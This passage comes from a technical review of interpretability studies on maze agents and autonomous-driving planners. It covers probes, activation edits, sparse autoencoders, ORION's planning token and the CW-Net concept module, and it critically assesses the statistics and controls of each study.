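*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a transformer to predict recorded goal-directed behaviour, without labels for the goals. Probes could identify the current subgoal with about 30% accuracy in the early layers and about 50% from the middle onwards. This is the closest of these experiments to behaviour cloning, and it suggests that a network can learn something about people's goals by copying their actions. It doesn't show that the network adopts those goals, since just predicting what a driver will do next also requires some idea of where the driver is going.

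*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combined behavioural tests with probes. The probes recovered the agent's position, its goal's location and several of its planned actions. In the behavioural tests, irrelevant cues that resembled goals still affected the agent. Someone who had only decoded the correct goal location could easily have missed this effect.

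### Preferences left over from training

The most systematic recent evidence on competing tendencies is behavioural. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents then had a second stage of training with a different object. Brown and Young placed 108 of these agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

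They gave every object a score for each agent and modelled the agent's choices as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}.$$

A difference of 1 means the agent chooses $A$ about 73% of the time. For pairs not used to fit the scores, the model correctly predicted the more frequent choice 89.73% of the time. The agents' choices were therefore fairly consistent, even though they had never had to choose between these objects during training.

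The scores also reflected each agent's training history. Agents continued to favour features of their first goal after training on a second, even when the second goal didn't share those features. If driving planners behave similarly, habits from behaviour cloning could survive later reinforcement learning with a different reward. Many developers now train planners in those two stages, but results from small maze agents, each trained only once, aren't enough to assume that planners behave the same way.

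It is also hard to predict which feature an agent will favour. Brown and Young's agents usually relied more on shape than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in an agent trained to reach a yellow line, which chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

Agents like these may be better described by the trade-offs they make than by a single goal. One such trade-off is how far an agent will walk for cheese before it settles for the corner. For a driving planner, the equivalent might be how many seconds of delay it accepts to give a cyclist another half metre of room, and whether that changes when the cyclist is harder to see.

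## Probing and changing predictions in small driving policies

Unlike a maze agent, a driving planner has to predict others' movements. An investigator can therefore look in its activations for predictions of where the other cars and the ego vehicle will be in a few seconds. Jeon and colleagues looked for both in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), using the same combination of probes and interventions that Bush and colleagues had applied to Sokoban.

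### Three policies and their driving

Jeon and colleagues tested three policies, which are networks that choose actions. The first learned by behaviour cloning. It has 1.4 million parameters, receives a short history of the scene and outputs a small movement and change of heading.

The second has 1.2 million parameters and takes only the present moment as input. It was trained by reinforcement learning, following the method in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025), in which copies of one network drive all the cars in a scene and learn from interacting with one another.

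The third is an existing model, which *SMART* (2024) describes as a transformer that generates the motion of many road users at once. It chooses each short movement in turn, much as Waymo's research planner does, and comes in versions with 7 million and 101 million parameters.

The scenes come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of over 100,000 traffic recordings, each nine seconds long. Jeon and colleagues trained the cloned policy on between 100 and 80,000 scenes and the reinforcement-learning policy on between 100 and 10,000, without changing the size of either network. These are some of their closed-loop results on scenes the policies had not seen in training:

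| Policy and number of training scenes | Reached the goal (%) | Hit another vehicle (%) | Left the road (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned, 100 | 30.2 | 18.3 | 35.2 |
| Cloned, 10,000 | 61.5 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Cloned, 80,000 | 58.7 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, 100 | 49.1 | 9.1 | 8.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, 10,000 | 98.9 | 2.3 | 3.4 |

The study's abstract calls the policies' closed-loop performance good, which is fair for the reinforcement-learning policy, but the cloned policy misses its goal about 40% of the time. The cloned policy also stops improving at around 10,000 to 20,000 training scenes. With only 1.4 million parameters, the network may be too small to benefit from more data.

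### A destination in the input

The cloned policy and the reinforcement-learning policy both receive a goal position as input. In the simulator that *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) describes, each car's goal is where its human driver was at the end of the nine-second recording.

This makes it harder to interpret a probe for the ego vehicle's future position. Five seconds into a recording, the goal is exactly where the recorded car will be four seconds later. A probe could predict that position by reading the goal coordinates, which the network may only have copied from its input.

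It also means that finding a representation of the goal inside either policy would reveal very little about the policy's implicit aim, because the goal in every recorded scene is where the human ended up. When Jeon and colleagues report that an edit turned a policy's plan back towards the goal, the edit also turned it back towards what the human did.

Moving the goal would separate the two, and Cornelisse and colleagues did something similar with their own, much smaller policy. They placed goals behind 27 cars in 13 scenes. The share of cars that reached their goal fell from 100% to 53.5%, and most of those that failed did not crash. Less than 2% of the cars in the training data made a U-turn or drove in reverse. After 15 minutes of further training on the same 13 scenes, every car reached its goal.

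This result doesn't distinguish between two explanations. The policy may have learned to drive forwards along the road more than to reach the point it was given, which would be goal misgeneralisation. Or the cars may have been trying to reach that point but not known how to turn round.

The reward in this recipe is unusually simple. A car gets 1 point for reaching its goal, loses 0.75 for a collision and loses 0.75 for leaving the road. Collisions don't end the episode. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, a car that hits another one once and still arrives scores

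$$1 - 0.75 = 0.25,$$

while a car that waits safely until time runs out scores 0. The training objective therefore favours arriving with one collision over not arriving at all. Cornelisse and colleagues did find more collisions and off-road driving among cars with distant goals, which had to squeeze past others to arrive in time. That is what one would expect from a policy that had learned this trade-off, though hurrying would make crashes more likely under almost any aim.

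### Probes for future positions

Jeon and colleagues divided the area around the ego vehicle into an 8 × 8 grid. One set of probes predicts which of the 64 cells each surrounding vehicle will be in after one, two, three or four seconds, and another set predicts the same for the ego vehicle. Each surrounding vehicle has its own list of 128 activations, so a probe for one future time has 64 × 128 = 8,192 weights.

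In the study's maps of the moments before a collision, an 8 × 8 grid covers an area of 100 by 100 metres, which makes each cell 12.5 metres across. Three lanes fit side by side in a cell, so a car can change lanes without leaving its cell.

Braking is also hard to detect over short time spans. After one second, a car that brakes at 2 metres per second squared from 10 metres per second is only 1 metre behind where it would have been at constant speed. After four seconds, it is 16 metres behind, enough to put it in a different cell.

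As a baseline, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw input. This table shows how much higher the policy's probe scored than the baseline, in percentage points of macro F1:

| What the probe predicts | 100 scenes | 1,000 scenes | 10,000 scenes | 80,000 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other vehicles in 1 s, cloned policy | 2.0 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| Other vehicles in 4 s, cloned policy | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
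| Other vehicles in 1 s, reinforcement learning | 4.9 | 7.3 | 5.6 | – |
| Other vehicles in 4 s, reinforcement learning | 5.7 | 6.8 | −0.8 | – |
| Ego vehicle in 1 s, cloned policy | 8.5 | 15.0 | 16.2 | 17.0 |
| Ego vehicle in 4 s, cloned policy | 17.8 | 20.7 | 18.9 | 18.0 |
| Ego vehicle in 1 s, reinforcement learning | 22.1 | 20.0 | 28.9 | – |
| Ego vehicle in 4 s, reinforcement learning | 12.2 | 15.7 | 27.7 | – |

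Both policies contain much more decodable information about the ego vehicle's future than about other vehicles' futures. For the cloned policy, the macro F1 is above 50% for the ego vehicle but stays below 10% for other vehicles even with all the data. Rarely entered cells lower the macro F1, but the forecast for other vehicles is still poor, and its score is far below the scores of 80% and above in Sokoban.

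The −0.8 is the most surprising entry because the best reinforcement-learning policy reaches its goal in 98.9% of scenes, yet a probe on its activations predicts other cars' positions four seconds ahead slightly less well than a probe on the raw input does. Jeon and colleagues suggest that this policy increasingly focuses on the near future and discards the rest. If so, it drives well in these scenes without a linear representation of where other cars are going, perhaps because reacting a second ahead is usually enough.

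The researchers trained both the policies and the probes on more data, which makes it harder to attribute the gains to the policies alone. For predictions one second ahead, the probe on the smallest cloned policy had 235,000 training examples, and the probe on the largest had 140 million. The baseline also had more data, so comparing the probes with it removes part of the problem. But activations that combine the whole scene may take more examples to decode than raw coordinates do, so some of the rise may still come from better probes.

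A separate result suggests that the cloned policy learns to focus on vehicles that will soon be nearby, but not to single out those it might hit. When the policy was trained on 100 scenes, its probe's advantage over the baseline barely depended on how close the other vehicle would come. With 10,000 or more scenes, the advantage was clearly larger for vehicles that would be near the ego vehicle a second later. Among nearby vehicles, though, the policy represented those driving away about as well as those approaching.

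Jeon and colleagues also compared early and late layers of the cloned policy. Other vehicles' positions were slightly easier to decode from early layers. With 5,000 scenes or more, the ego vehicle's position one second ahead was slightly easier to decode from late layers. One would expect this order if the network first represents the traffic and then uses it to work out a path, but the differences are under 2 points.

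An earlier workshop paper by Jeon, Kim and colleagues, *Interpreting the Planning and Reasoning Ability of Imitation Learning in Autonomous Driving*, probed only an imitation policy, using up to 10,000 scenes, and left interventions to future work. It already reported F1 scores under 20% for other vehicles and poor driving on empty roads.

(The list of inputs in the 2026 study says that the policies also receive the goals of surrounding vehicles, which would make those vehicles' movements much easier to predict. This is probably a mistake. The same list contains no current positions for those vehicles, and Cornelisse and colleagues' otherwise similar list has relative positions and no goals.)

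### Driving with fewer cars

Jeon and colleagues tested how driving policies use other cars by removing a random share of the vehicles from each of 10,000 validation scenes. When the ego vehicle was alone, both the cloned and the reinforcement-learning policy left the road more often and made less progress towards the goal. These declines were smaller for policies trained on more scenes. If the policies used other cars only to avoid hitting them, removing the cars should have made driving easier.

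The researchers conclude that the policies partly depend on other vehicles in a spurious way. This is consistent with the policies having learned to follow the vehicle in front, which works well as long as there is one. The input still included the goal, so the policies still had the information about where to go.

There are at least two other explanations. First, Jeon and colleagues point out that empty roads are rare in the Waymo recordings, and a network can behave badly on any unfamiliar input without having relied on the missing part. Second, the other cars may provide useful information. The policies receive at most the nearest 200 points of the road map and, according to the list of inputs, no traffic lights, so the surrounding cars could help show where the lane goes and when it is clear to move. Using them this way would be no more spurious than a human driver using tail lights in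 fog.

To look for a cause, Jeon and colleagues compared the decoded plans in the 100 scenes where driving alone did the most harm. In the scene they show, the lone car crashes after about four seconds, after which its decoded plan no longer leads to the goal. With traffic present, the car crashes after about six seconds but continues to plan towards the goal and gets back on its path. They suspect that the collapse of the plan causes the poor driving, but they describe the crash as coming first, so the collapse can't have caused the crash in this scene.

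### The last second before a collision

Average scores could hide what matters most, which is whether a policy predicts the movements of a car it is about to hit. Jeon and colleagues therefore took validation episodes that ended in a collision and looked at the output of the other-vehicle probe 40, 30, 20 and 10 steps beforehand, or four seconds to one second. For each cell of the grid, they compared the probability $w$ that the probe gave in a short window before the collision with its average $a$ over whole episodes:

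$$\frac{w - a}{a}.$$

A value of 0.5 means that the probe's probability was 50% higher than usual. If the policy anticipated the collision, high values should appear near the other vehicle several seconds ahead.

For the cloned policy, the values were weak and scattered until the final 10 steps, when they concentrated near the ego vehicle. The pattern was similar for the reinforcement-learning policy, but it crashed so rarely that many cells had fewer than 100 cases, and the researchers left those cells out.

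One second is usually too late, because a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs about 1.7 seconds to stop even when braking hard at 6 metres per second squared. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the policies fail to emphasise the relevant vehicle early enough to avoid the crash.

This conclusion is less secure because every episode in the analysis ended in a crash. If the policy usually detects a dangerous car three seconds ahead and steers around it, the data exclude those episodes and contain only the minority in which it detected the car late. The results describe what went wrong in the crashes, but they don't show how early the policy normally detects danger. Measuring that would require the same maps for near misses.

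Averaging over many crashes may also have scattered the early values. Four seconds before a crash, the other car could be 40 metres ahead, off to one side at a junction, or behind. Even if the policy emphasised that car every time, the average would spread the extra probability over many cells. One second before, the other car is nearly always in one of the few cells around the ego vehicle, so the average would be concentrated there anyway.

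### Writing a prediction into the network

All these results come from reading activations or removing cars from the scene. Jeon and colleagues directly changed a policy's predictions about other vehicles to find out whether the policy uses those predictions when it plans.

They chose one surrounding vehicle $o$ and took its 128 activations $g_o$ from an early layer. They then decided where the network should "expect" that vehicle to be and added the corresponding probe weights:

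$$g'_o = g_o + \frac{\alpha}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} w_l^s.$$

Here $w_l^s$ is the list of weights that the other-vehicle probe learned for cell $l$ at future time $s$, $S$ is the set of future times, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The edit leaves the activations of all other vehicles, including the ego vehicle, unchanged. The later layers then run as usual, and a second probe reads the ego vehicle's planned positions from their output.

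In Sokoban, adding a probe's weights always raised that probe's score for the chosen class. Here the researchers add an average over several future times, so the new score for cell $l$ at time $s$ is

$$w_l^s \cdot g'_o = w_l^s \cdot g_o + \frac{\alpha}{|S|} \sum_{s' \in S} w_l^s \cdot w_l^{s'}.$$

If the four lists of weights are unrelated, the score rises by only a quarter as much as it would from adding $\alpha\,w_l^s$ alone. If the lists partly oppose one another, the score might not rise at all. The edit is therefore less precise than the one used in Sokoban, and it may sometimes fail to insert the intended prediction.

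The team used this edit in two tests. The adaptiveness test moves another vehicle's predicted position onto the ego vehicle's planned path and checks whether the plan changes to avoid it. In one example, the team kept the car ahead in the cells the ego vehicle was due to enter, and the decoded plan slowed down behind it.

The recovery test uses scenes where the policy's prediction about another vehicle is wrong. The researchers replace it with the correct one and check whether the ego vehicle's plan becomes safer or closer to the recorded path.

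### How often the plan changed

For each policy, the team labelled 100 validation scenes by hand and dropped unsuitable ones, such as scenes with very short paths or only one car. These are the numbers of remaining cases in which the decoded plan changed as intended, with 95% intervals calculated from the published counts:

| | Cloned policy | Reinforcement learning | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptiveness | 28 of 43 | 32 of 53 | 33 of 51 |
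| Recovery | 8 of 16 | 5 of 5 | 7 of 13 |
| Both tests | 36 of 59 (61%) | 37 of 58 (64%) | 40 of 64 (63%) |
| 95% interval for both tests | 48–72% | 51–75% | 50–73% |

The intervals come from a standard formula for proportions, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson. For a share $\hat p$ of $n$ cases, with $z = 1.96$, it gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

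With $\hat p = 36/59$ and $n = 59$, this is $0.60 \pm 0.12$. The three policies can't be ranked on these figures, because the intervals overlap almost completely.

The recovery results are even weaker. According to the abstract, correcting mistaken predictions improves planning towards safer paths, but the evidence is only 34 cases across all three policies, of which 20 succeeded. For the cloned policy alone, 8 of 16 cases succeeded, and the interval for the success rate is 28% to 72%.

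An appendix breaks down the adaptiveness cases by the change that the researchers expected:

| Expected change | Cloned policy | Reinforcement learning | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a different route | 20 of 23 | 12 of 21 | 13 of 23 |
| Speed up | 4 of 15 | 11 of 16 | 13 of 18 |
| Slow down | 4 of 5 | 9 of 16 | 8 of 9 |

(The SMART column adds up to 34 of 50, although the same appendix gives 33 of 51 for adaptiveness, so at least one case has been miscounted.)

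The cloned policy stands out because it changed route or slowed down in 24 of 28 cases but sped up in only 4 of 15, a difference too large to put down to chance. Perhaps it learned to change its plan when a car is in the way but not to speed up when a gap opens. A policy trained to copy cautious drivers could easily learn this.

The researchers' expectations may also be partly responsible for the failures. In two of the failures they describe, they made the cars behind the ego vehicle go faster and expected it to speed up, but many good drivers would not speed up in response.

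### How much the test establishes

The testers also chose which vehicle to edit, where to put it and what response to expect. The intervals above account only for the small number of cases, not these choices.

The lack of a proper control is a more serious problem. In Sokoban, random vectors often had success rates of about 30%, so a success rate of 61% is hard to interpret on its own. Jeon and colleagues wrote in a random cell in five illustrated recovery cases. The plan stayed the same in some, led to the wrong destination in one, and became a zigzag in another. They give no success rate for random cells and report no test with random vectors of the same length. A meaningless disturbance could therefore explain some of the changes, especially where the researchers expected a different route and a car could leave its old path in many ways.

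The other main weakness is that the car never drove with the edited activations. In Sokoban, success meant a solved level, but Jeon and colleagues counted an edit as successful if it changed the output of a second probe. That probe is often wrong about where the car will go, and a change in its output doesn't guarantee a change in steering or braking. With 12.5-metre cells, it could also miss a small swerve that would have prevented a crash, or register a change when the planned position moves only a metre across a cell boundary.

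Direct leakage of the edit from the other vehicle's activations into the ego vehicle's is also a poor explanation for the successes on the adaptiveness test. Leakage is a possible concern because both probes use similar grids, but it should pull the ego vehicle's decoded position *towards* the cell that the researchers wrote in, and the test counts movement away from that cell.

Information about other vehicles likely affects the planned path in all three policies. The result is more convincing because the networks learned in very different ways and because the cloned policy responded selectively. In that policy, traffic is slightly easier to decode in early layers and the ego vehicle's path in late ones, which is also consistent with this effect. We don't know how strong the effect is or how often it reaches the controls.

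### From predictions to aims

Jeon and colleagues changed the predictions about other vehicles but not the ego vehicle's plan, so their experiments don't test the third of Bush and colleagues' conditions, that an agent's plans influence what it does. A probe can decode where the ego vehicle will be in four seconds, but nobody has shown that writing a different position into these policies makes the car go there. The decoded path could be a by-product of choosing the next action, just as a ball's speed predicts where it will land.

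The tests also provide some evidence on the second condition, that an agent evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences. If a plan changes when another car is expected in its way, the network may have checked the plan for conflicts. But a heuristic such as "slow down when there is a car ahead" could produce the same change. If the edit only made the network register a car ahead, this heuristic would pass the adaptiveness test without comparing two futures or representing a collision.

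The changed plans also don't show what a policy is aiming for. A policy might leave an occupied cell because it favours avoiding collisions, because it keeps a usual gap, or because recorded drivers were rarely that close to another car. All of these lead to the same change in the adaptiveness test. The features used for SMART's raw-input baseline include position, heading, speed and type but no goal. SMART responded about as often as the policies that do receive a goal, which suggests that avoiding other cars in this test doesn't depend on being given a destination.

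If the reinforcement-learning policy was trained with the reward values from Cornelisse and colleagues' recipe, it could have learned to collide when that was the only way to reach its goal in time. In the adaptiveness test, the researchers put a car in the way and looked for any plan that avoided it. They didn't vary how much time the policy had left to reach its goal, so a policy with this behavior could have passed.

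## Reading larger and camera-based driving planners

Jeon and colleagues trained small policies that receive the positions of other road users as numbers. A planner that works from cameras has to find those road users first, and the largest planners have thousands of times as many parameters. Researchers have begun to study the internals of some of these planners too.

### Steering a forecast with a speed vector

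A motion forecaster predicts where road users will go but doesn't drive a car. In *Words in Motion* (2025), Taş and Wagner studied three forecasting transformers, Wayformer, HPTR and RedMotion. Each predicts six possible paths for a road user from its recent movement, the other traffic, the map and the traffic lights. The networks are small, with vectors of only 128 activations, though the project page doesn't list their parameter counts.

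The researchers sorted movements into classes a person could name. Speed, for example, is low below 25 km/h, moderate up to 50 km/h and high above that. They trained probes to predict the classes from the activations. On the Waymo recordings, the speed probe for RedMotion predicted the correct class 94.5% of the time.

To steer the forecast, they compared the activations for fast and slow road users and extracted the main direction $v$ in which the two groups differ. They call this a control vector, and they add a multiple of it to the activations:

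$$h' = h + \tau v.$$

The best version gives fine control over the forecast speed. Setting $\tau = -50$ lowers that speed by about 50%, and the relation stays nearly linear up to an increase of about 50%.

That control depended on the training data. When Taş and Wagner trained RedMotion on another dataset, Argoverse 2, the speed probe was right only 75.3% of the time, and the speed vector slowed the forecasts by at most 3%.

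The vector also may not represent speed in particular. The researchers built another vector that points from pedestrians to vehicles, and it lies only 7.8 degrees from the speed vector (a cosine of 0.99). Making a road user "faster" is therefore almost the same edit as making it "more like a vehicle", which is unsurprising because vehicles usually move faster than pedestrians. An investigator who had found only one of these vectors could easily have given it too specific a name.

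Taş and Wagner take their vectors from the activations for past movement and add them back to those activations. Steering may therefore have much the same effect as giving the network an input in which the car had been moving more slowly. Mini and colleagues' cheese vector had a similar limitation, since subtracting it usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Taş and Wagner found a feature of the scene, namely how a road user is moving. They didn't test for look-ahead, and a forecaster doesn't choose a manoeuvre of its own.

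### Splitting activations into features

A probe can detect only what researchers train it to detect. In Mini PacMan, Bush and colleagues tried several labels before finding one that the activations predicted. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few active features, and researchers work out afterwards what each feature represents.

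The method is popular because single activations are hard to interpret. One activation might respond to both brake lights and left-hand bends, probably because networks represent more features than they have activations. Allowing only a few features to be active at once encourages the autoencoder to learn separate features for brake lights and bends.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, applied this to a planner that receives input from a single front camera, four seconds of the car's own motion, and a route instruction (left, right or straight). The planner starts with a query, a list of 384 numbers containing only the motion and the instruction. Four transformer blocks then add information from the image. The planner uses the final query to generate 50 candidate paths for the next five seconds. A scoring part estimates how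 far each path is from the one a human would drive, and the planner picks the path with the lowest estimate.

The study doesn't give a total parameter count, but its description implies about 9 million in the four blocks, not counting a pretrained image network that the researchers left unchanged. On Waymo's camera recordings, the planner's average path error was 1.40 metres, slightly lower than the 1.48 to 1.50 metres of three comparable planners.

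Let $x$ be the query after one of the blocks, rescaled to a standard size. The autoencoder computes features $z$ and a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x,\ 24)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z.$$

TopK keeps the 24 largest values and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ until $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$. The autoencoder in this study has 384 features, equal to the number of activations. Researchers often use many more features than activations so that the autoencoder can represent more concepts separately.

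### Reading back the route instruction

After the last block, many features tend to be active in the same scenes. Gagvani and colleagues grouped them by how often they are active together and found four clusters, containing 161 features. One cluster is most active when the car is driving straight and slowly, one when it is driving straight and fast, one in left turns, and one in right turns. Assigning each scene to its most active cluster recovers the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy.

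This is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers gave the planner the instruction as part of its query, so the clusters mostly show that it is still there four blocks later. Accuracy is lower for turns, at 92.9% for left and 86.4% for right, compared with 99.8% for straight. Those figures imply that the instruction is "straight" in roughly 80% to 90% of the scenes, so always answering "straight" would be right most of the time.

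A more informative test measures how much the image contributes. The researchers ran 9,000 images through the planner with each of the three instructions and with two motion histories, one of a stopped car and one of a car driving steadily. They then calculated how much of the variation in the features came from each input:

| Source of variation | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Route instruction alone | 26.1 |
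| Motion history alone | 24.0 |
| Instruction and history in combination | 16.9 |
| Image alone | 14.3 |
| Image in combination with the other inputs | 18.5 |

The image plays a part in about a third of the variation, and the other two-thirds come only from the instruction and the car's motion. The test probably understates the image's role in ordinary driving, because it paired every image with all six combinations, including ones that don't suit the scene. Even so, a planner whose final features depend this heavily on the car's motion could be prone to the ego-status shortcut that Li and colleagues described.

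The image affects the path in at least some scenes. The researchers used an image-editing model to turn green lights red, or to add stop signs and pedestrians, while keeping the other inputs the same. In one example, a red light changed the chosen path from driving on to a full stop, and a small set of features changed sharply. Other edits, including the addition of a clearly visible stop sign, had little or no effect on the path.

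### Turning up one feature

To find out what a feature does, Gagvani and colleagues increased it and ran the rest of the planner:

$$z_i' = \max(0,\ z_i + \alpha s_i).$$

Here $s_i$ is a typical size for feature $i$, and $\alpha$ goes up to 2. They tested each feature in the 64 scenes where it was most active. These are the results for the feature that controlled each aspect of the path best:

| Aspect of the chosen path | Average change (standard deviations) | Scenes with a consistent response (%) |
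|---|---|---|
| Amount of braking | 0.72 | 100 |
| Final sideways position | 0.43 | 95 |
| Curvature | 0.47 | 64 |

The braking result is quite strong, since increasing the feature increased braking in all 64 scenes. But the reported features are the best of 340, and the researchers chose them using the same measurements that the table reports. They also don't compare the results with random changes of the same size, which succeeded surprisingly often in Sokoban.

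The results for features in general are much weaker. If a feature becomes more active when a light turns red, increasing its activity should make the car brake harder. Predictions of this kind were correct in 61% of the cases tested, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edited image and its effect on braking was 0.172, so the response explains only about 3% of the variation in the effect.

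A feature's correlation with an action is also a poor guide to its effect on that action. For 270 features, the researchers compared the direction of each feature's correlation with braking in unedited scenes with the direction braking changed when they increased the feature. The directions agreed for 56.7% of features. For curvature, they agreed for only 40.3%, which is worse than chance. Someone who named features by looking at the scenes where they are active would often be wrong about what they do. Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar gap in Sokoban between probes that predict the agent's movement and channels that control it.

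All these tests were open-loop, and nobody has let the planner drive with an altered feature.

The study found scene features and a route instruction that the planner had been given, but it doesn't identify an aim. An obvious place to look for one is the part of the planner that scores and ranks 50 futures in every scene. Training pushed those scores towards predicted closeness to human driving, but an objective based on copying doesn't establish what the planner aims for. An investigator could test which properties of a path lower its score when everything else stays the same.

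The scoring part also makes a lot of mistakes. On average, the path it chooses is the 16.7th closest of the 50 to the one the human drove. When the researchers added a small network that corrects the scores using the autoencoder's features, the average rank improved to 15.6 and the path error fell by 3.44%. The same kind of correction using raw activations reduced the error by 2.74%, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on splitting the activations into features. As with Leela's forgotten puzzles, the network often produces a better path than the one it selects, at least if "better" means closer to the human's.

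### A plan in a single token

Some larger planners contain a language model. *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (Babu, Coors and colleagues, 2026) studies one of these, ORION. A perception network turns images from six cameras into several hundred tokens describing objects and the road. A language model processes these together with a fixed text prompt and a special planning token at the end. A small planner network then turns the planning token into a path for the next three seconds.

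The language model has 32 layers, and the planning token is a list of 4,096 activations. The study doesn't give ORION's total number of parameters, but those dimensions match the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA language model. That makes this network several thousand times the size of Jeon and colleagues' cloned policy.

This design helps investigators because the language model can affect the path only through one token. Babu and colleagues took that token from every layer and fed it to the unchanged planner network. The method is a version of the logit lens that Sandmann and colleagues used on Leela, except that it outputs a path instead of a chess move.

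They also trained probes to predict which of six navigation commands applied, such as turning left at the junction. The probes were 97.7% accurate after the first layer, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The language model never receives the command, so the information must come from the scene. For instance, a car waiting in a left-turn lane is probably about to turn left.

The 97.7% is probably too high. The researchers split frames between training and testing without keeping each drive together, so the probe could be tested on a frame almost identical to one it had learned from. They acknowledge this. They also didn't change the decoded command to see whether the path changed, so the command may only describe where the car is.

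The planner network produces a separate path for each command, and the tests use the correct command to select one, so the path doesn't depend on the language model working out the command. Supplying the correct command lowers the measured errors because the planner never has to choose between turning left and going straight.

### Why early layers look worse than they are

The command was easy to decode after one layer, but the planner network produced very inaccurate paths from the same token at that layer. Its errors fell gradually through the middle layers and were lowest at the last one. This might suggest that ORION determines where to go almost immediately and computes the path much later.

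That conclusion is doubtful because the planner network was trained only on final-layer tokens. For example, the final layer might represent a sharp left turn by a large value in activation 5, while the first layer represents it by a small value in activation 40. A probe trained on the first layer would detect the turn from activation 40, but the planner network would still respond to activation 5, where the first layer may have stored something unrelated.

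Babu and colleagues therefore trained an adapter, a small network that converts a first-layer planning token into the form of a final-layer one. They also trained a larger version that can use all the first-layer tokens, including those from the cameras. These are the average path errors on 500 test frames:

| Input to the unchanged planner network | Average error (m) |
|---|---|
| First-layer planning token | 8.51 |
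| First-layer planning token after the adapter | 3.47 |
| All first-layer tokens after the larger adapter | 2.98 |
| Final-layer planning token | 2.17 |

The adapter removes about 80% of the gap between the first and last layers. Format therefore explains much of the first layer's poor result, and the researchers conclude that planning information is present early in the network.

That is reasonable if "planning information" means what is needed to work out a path, but it doesn't show that the first layer already contains a path. The adapter reduces 4,096 numbers to 1,024 and expands them again, which takes about 8 million weights, so it is large enough to do some of the planning itself. (The study gives about 1 million weights, which doesn't fit those dimensions.) The larger adapter almost certainly does some of the planning, because its error stays near 3 metres when it can use only the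 camera tokens but rises to 5.92 metres when it can use only the planning token.

It would also help to test a simple baseline, an adapter that ignores the scene and always outputs the same average token. Because the correct command selects the path, this adapter would still produce a typical left turn for "left" and a typical straight path for "straight", and it might do much better than 8.51 metres. The researchers don't report that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the improvement to 3.47 metres depends on the particular scene.

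The results on removing layers give another reason to be careful when reading a plan layer by layer. Near the end of the network, the error from the unchanged planner network rises sharply, then falls again at the final layer. When the researchers deleted the layers that looked worst, starting in this region, the first deletion alone raised the final error by 27%. Deleting eight other layers, chosen because they hardly changed the direction of the planning token, raised it by only about 5%. So a layer can be important to the final path even when the planner network can't use its output directly.

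The researchers found that a probe can decode an intended manoeuvre from ORION, and that a path becomes readable late. They did not test whether ORION represents the consequences of that path or compares it with others. They tested one trained version of the model on recordings from a simulator, without letting it drive.

### Forcing a planner to use named concepts

Developers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional built CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network) by inserting a module into the middle of an existing planner. The module estimates the probability of concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and the last part of the planner has to choose a path using those concepts. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the module learned from 130 million labelled scenes, and that the developers also trained it to imitate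 the original planner's decisions. Neither this article nor Motional's own account gives the planner's size.

The developers tested CW-Net on a real Motional robotaxi, on a private track with a safety driver. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a car that kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver assumed the cone was the reason, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that didn't exist.

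In another test, a separate emergency braking system kept stopping the car for a cyclist. The driver assumed the planner was responding to the cyclist, but the display showed that it wasn't, and the planner's own path would have led to a collision. After learning this, the driver became more careful around cyclists. The two accounts differ slightly on the cause. According to MIT News, the model wasn't properly set up to detect the cyclist, while Tomov says the car did detect the cyclist but the planner didn't base its decision on that.

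In that test, the explanation changed what the driver predicted in a way that mattered for safety.

According to MIT News, CW-Net's explanations helped safety drivers predict the car's behaviour more accurately, and a larger online study with non-experts had similar results. The article gives no figures for either improvement. A newsletter article, The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, adds that the developers call CW-Net a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner, and that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. This delay could be a serious problem when a collision is a second away.

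The developers describe the explanations as causally faithful because the planner has to use the concepts when it chooses a path. This is an advantage over a probe, but the guarantee applies only to the planner with the module inside it. Tomov reports that this planner scored within 1% of leading planners on a benchmark. However, the coin and maze experiments showed that two networks can perform almost equally well for different reasons, so the concepts may not explain the original planner.

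The concept names may also be less exact than they look. The last part of the planner receives probabilities, and training could make a probability of 0.7 for "close to cyclist" carry information about something else, such as a narrow lane. Testing whether this happens in CW-Net would require changing one concept at a time.

CW-Net identifies the scene features that affect a decision, which was enough to explain the cone and the cyclist. It doesn't show why the planner prefers to stop for a vehicle, how much delay it would accept to avoid one, or whether it compared stopping with driving around it.

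### Planners that write down their reasons

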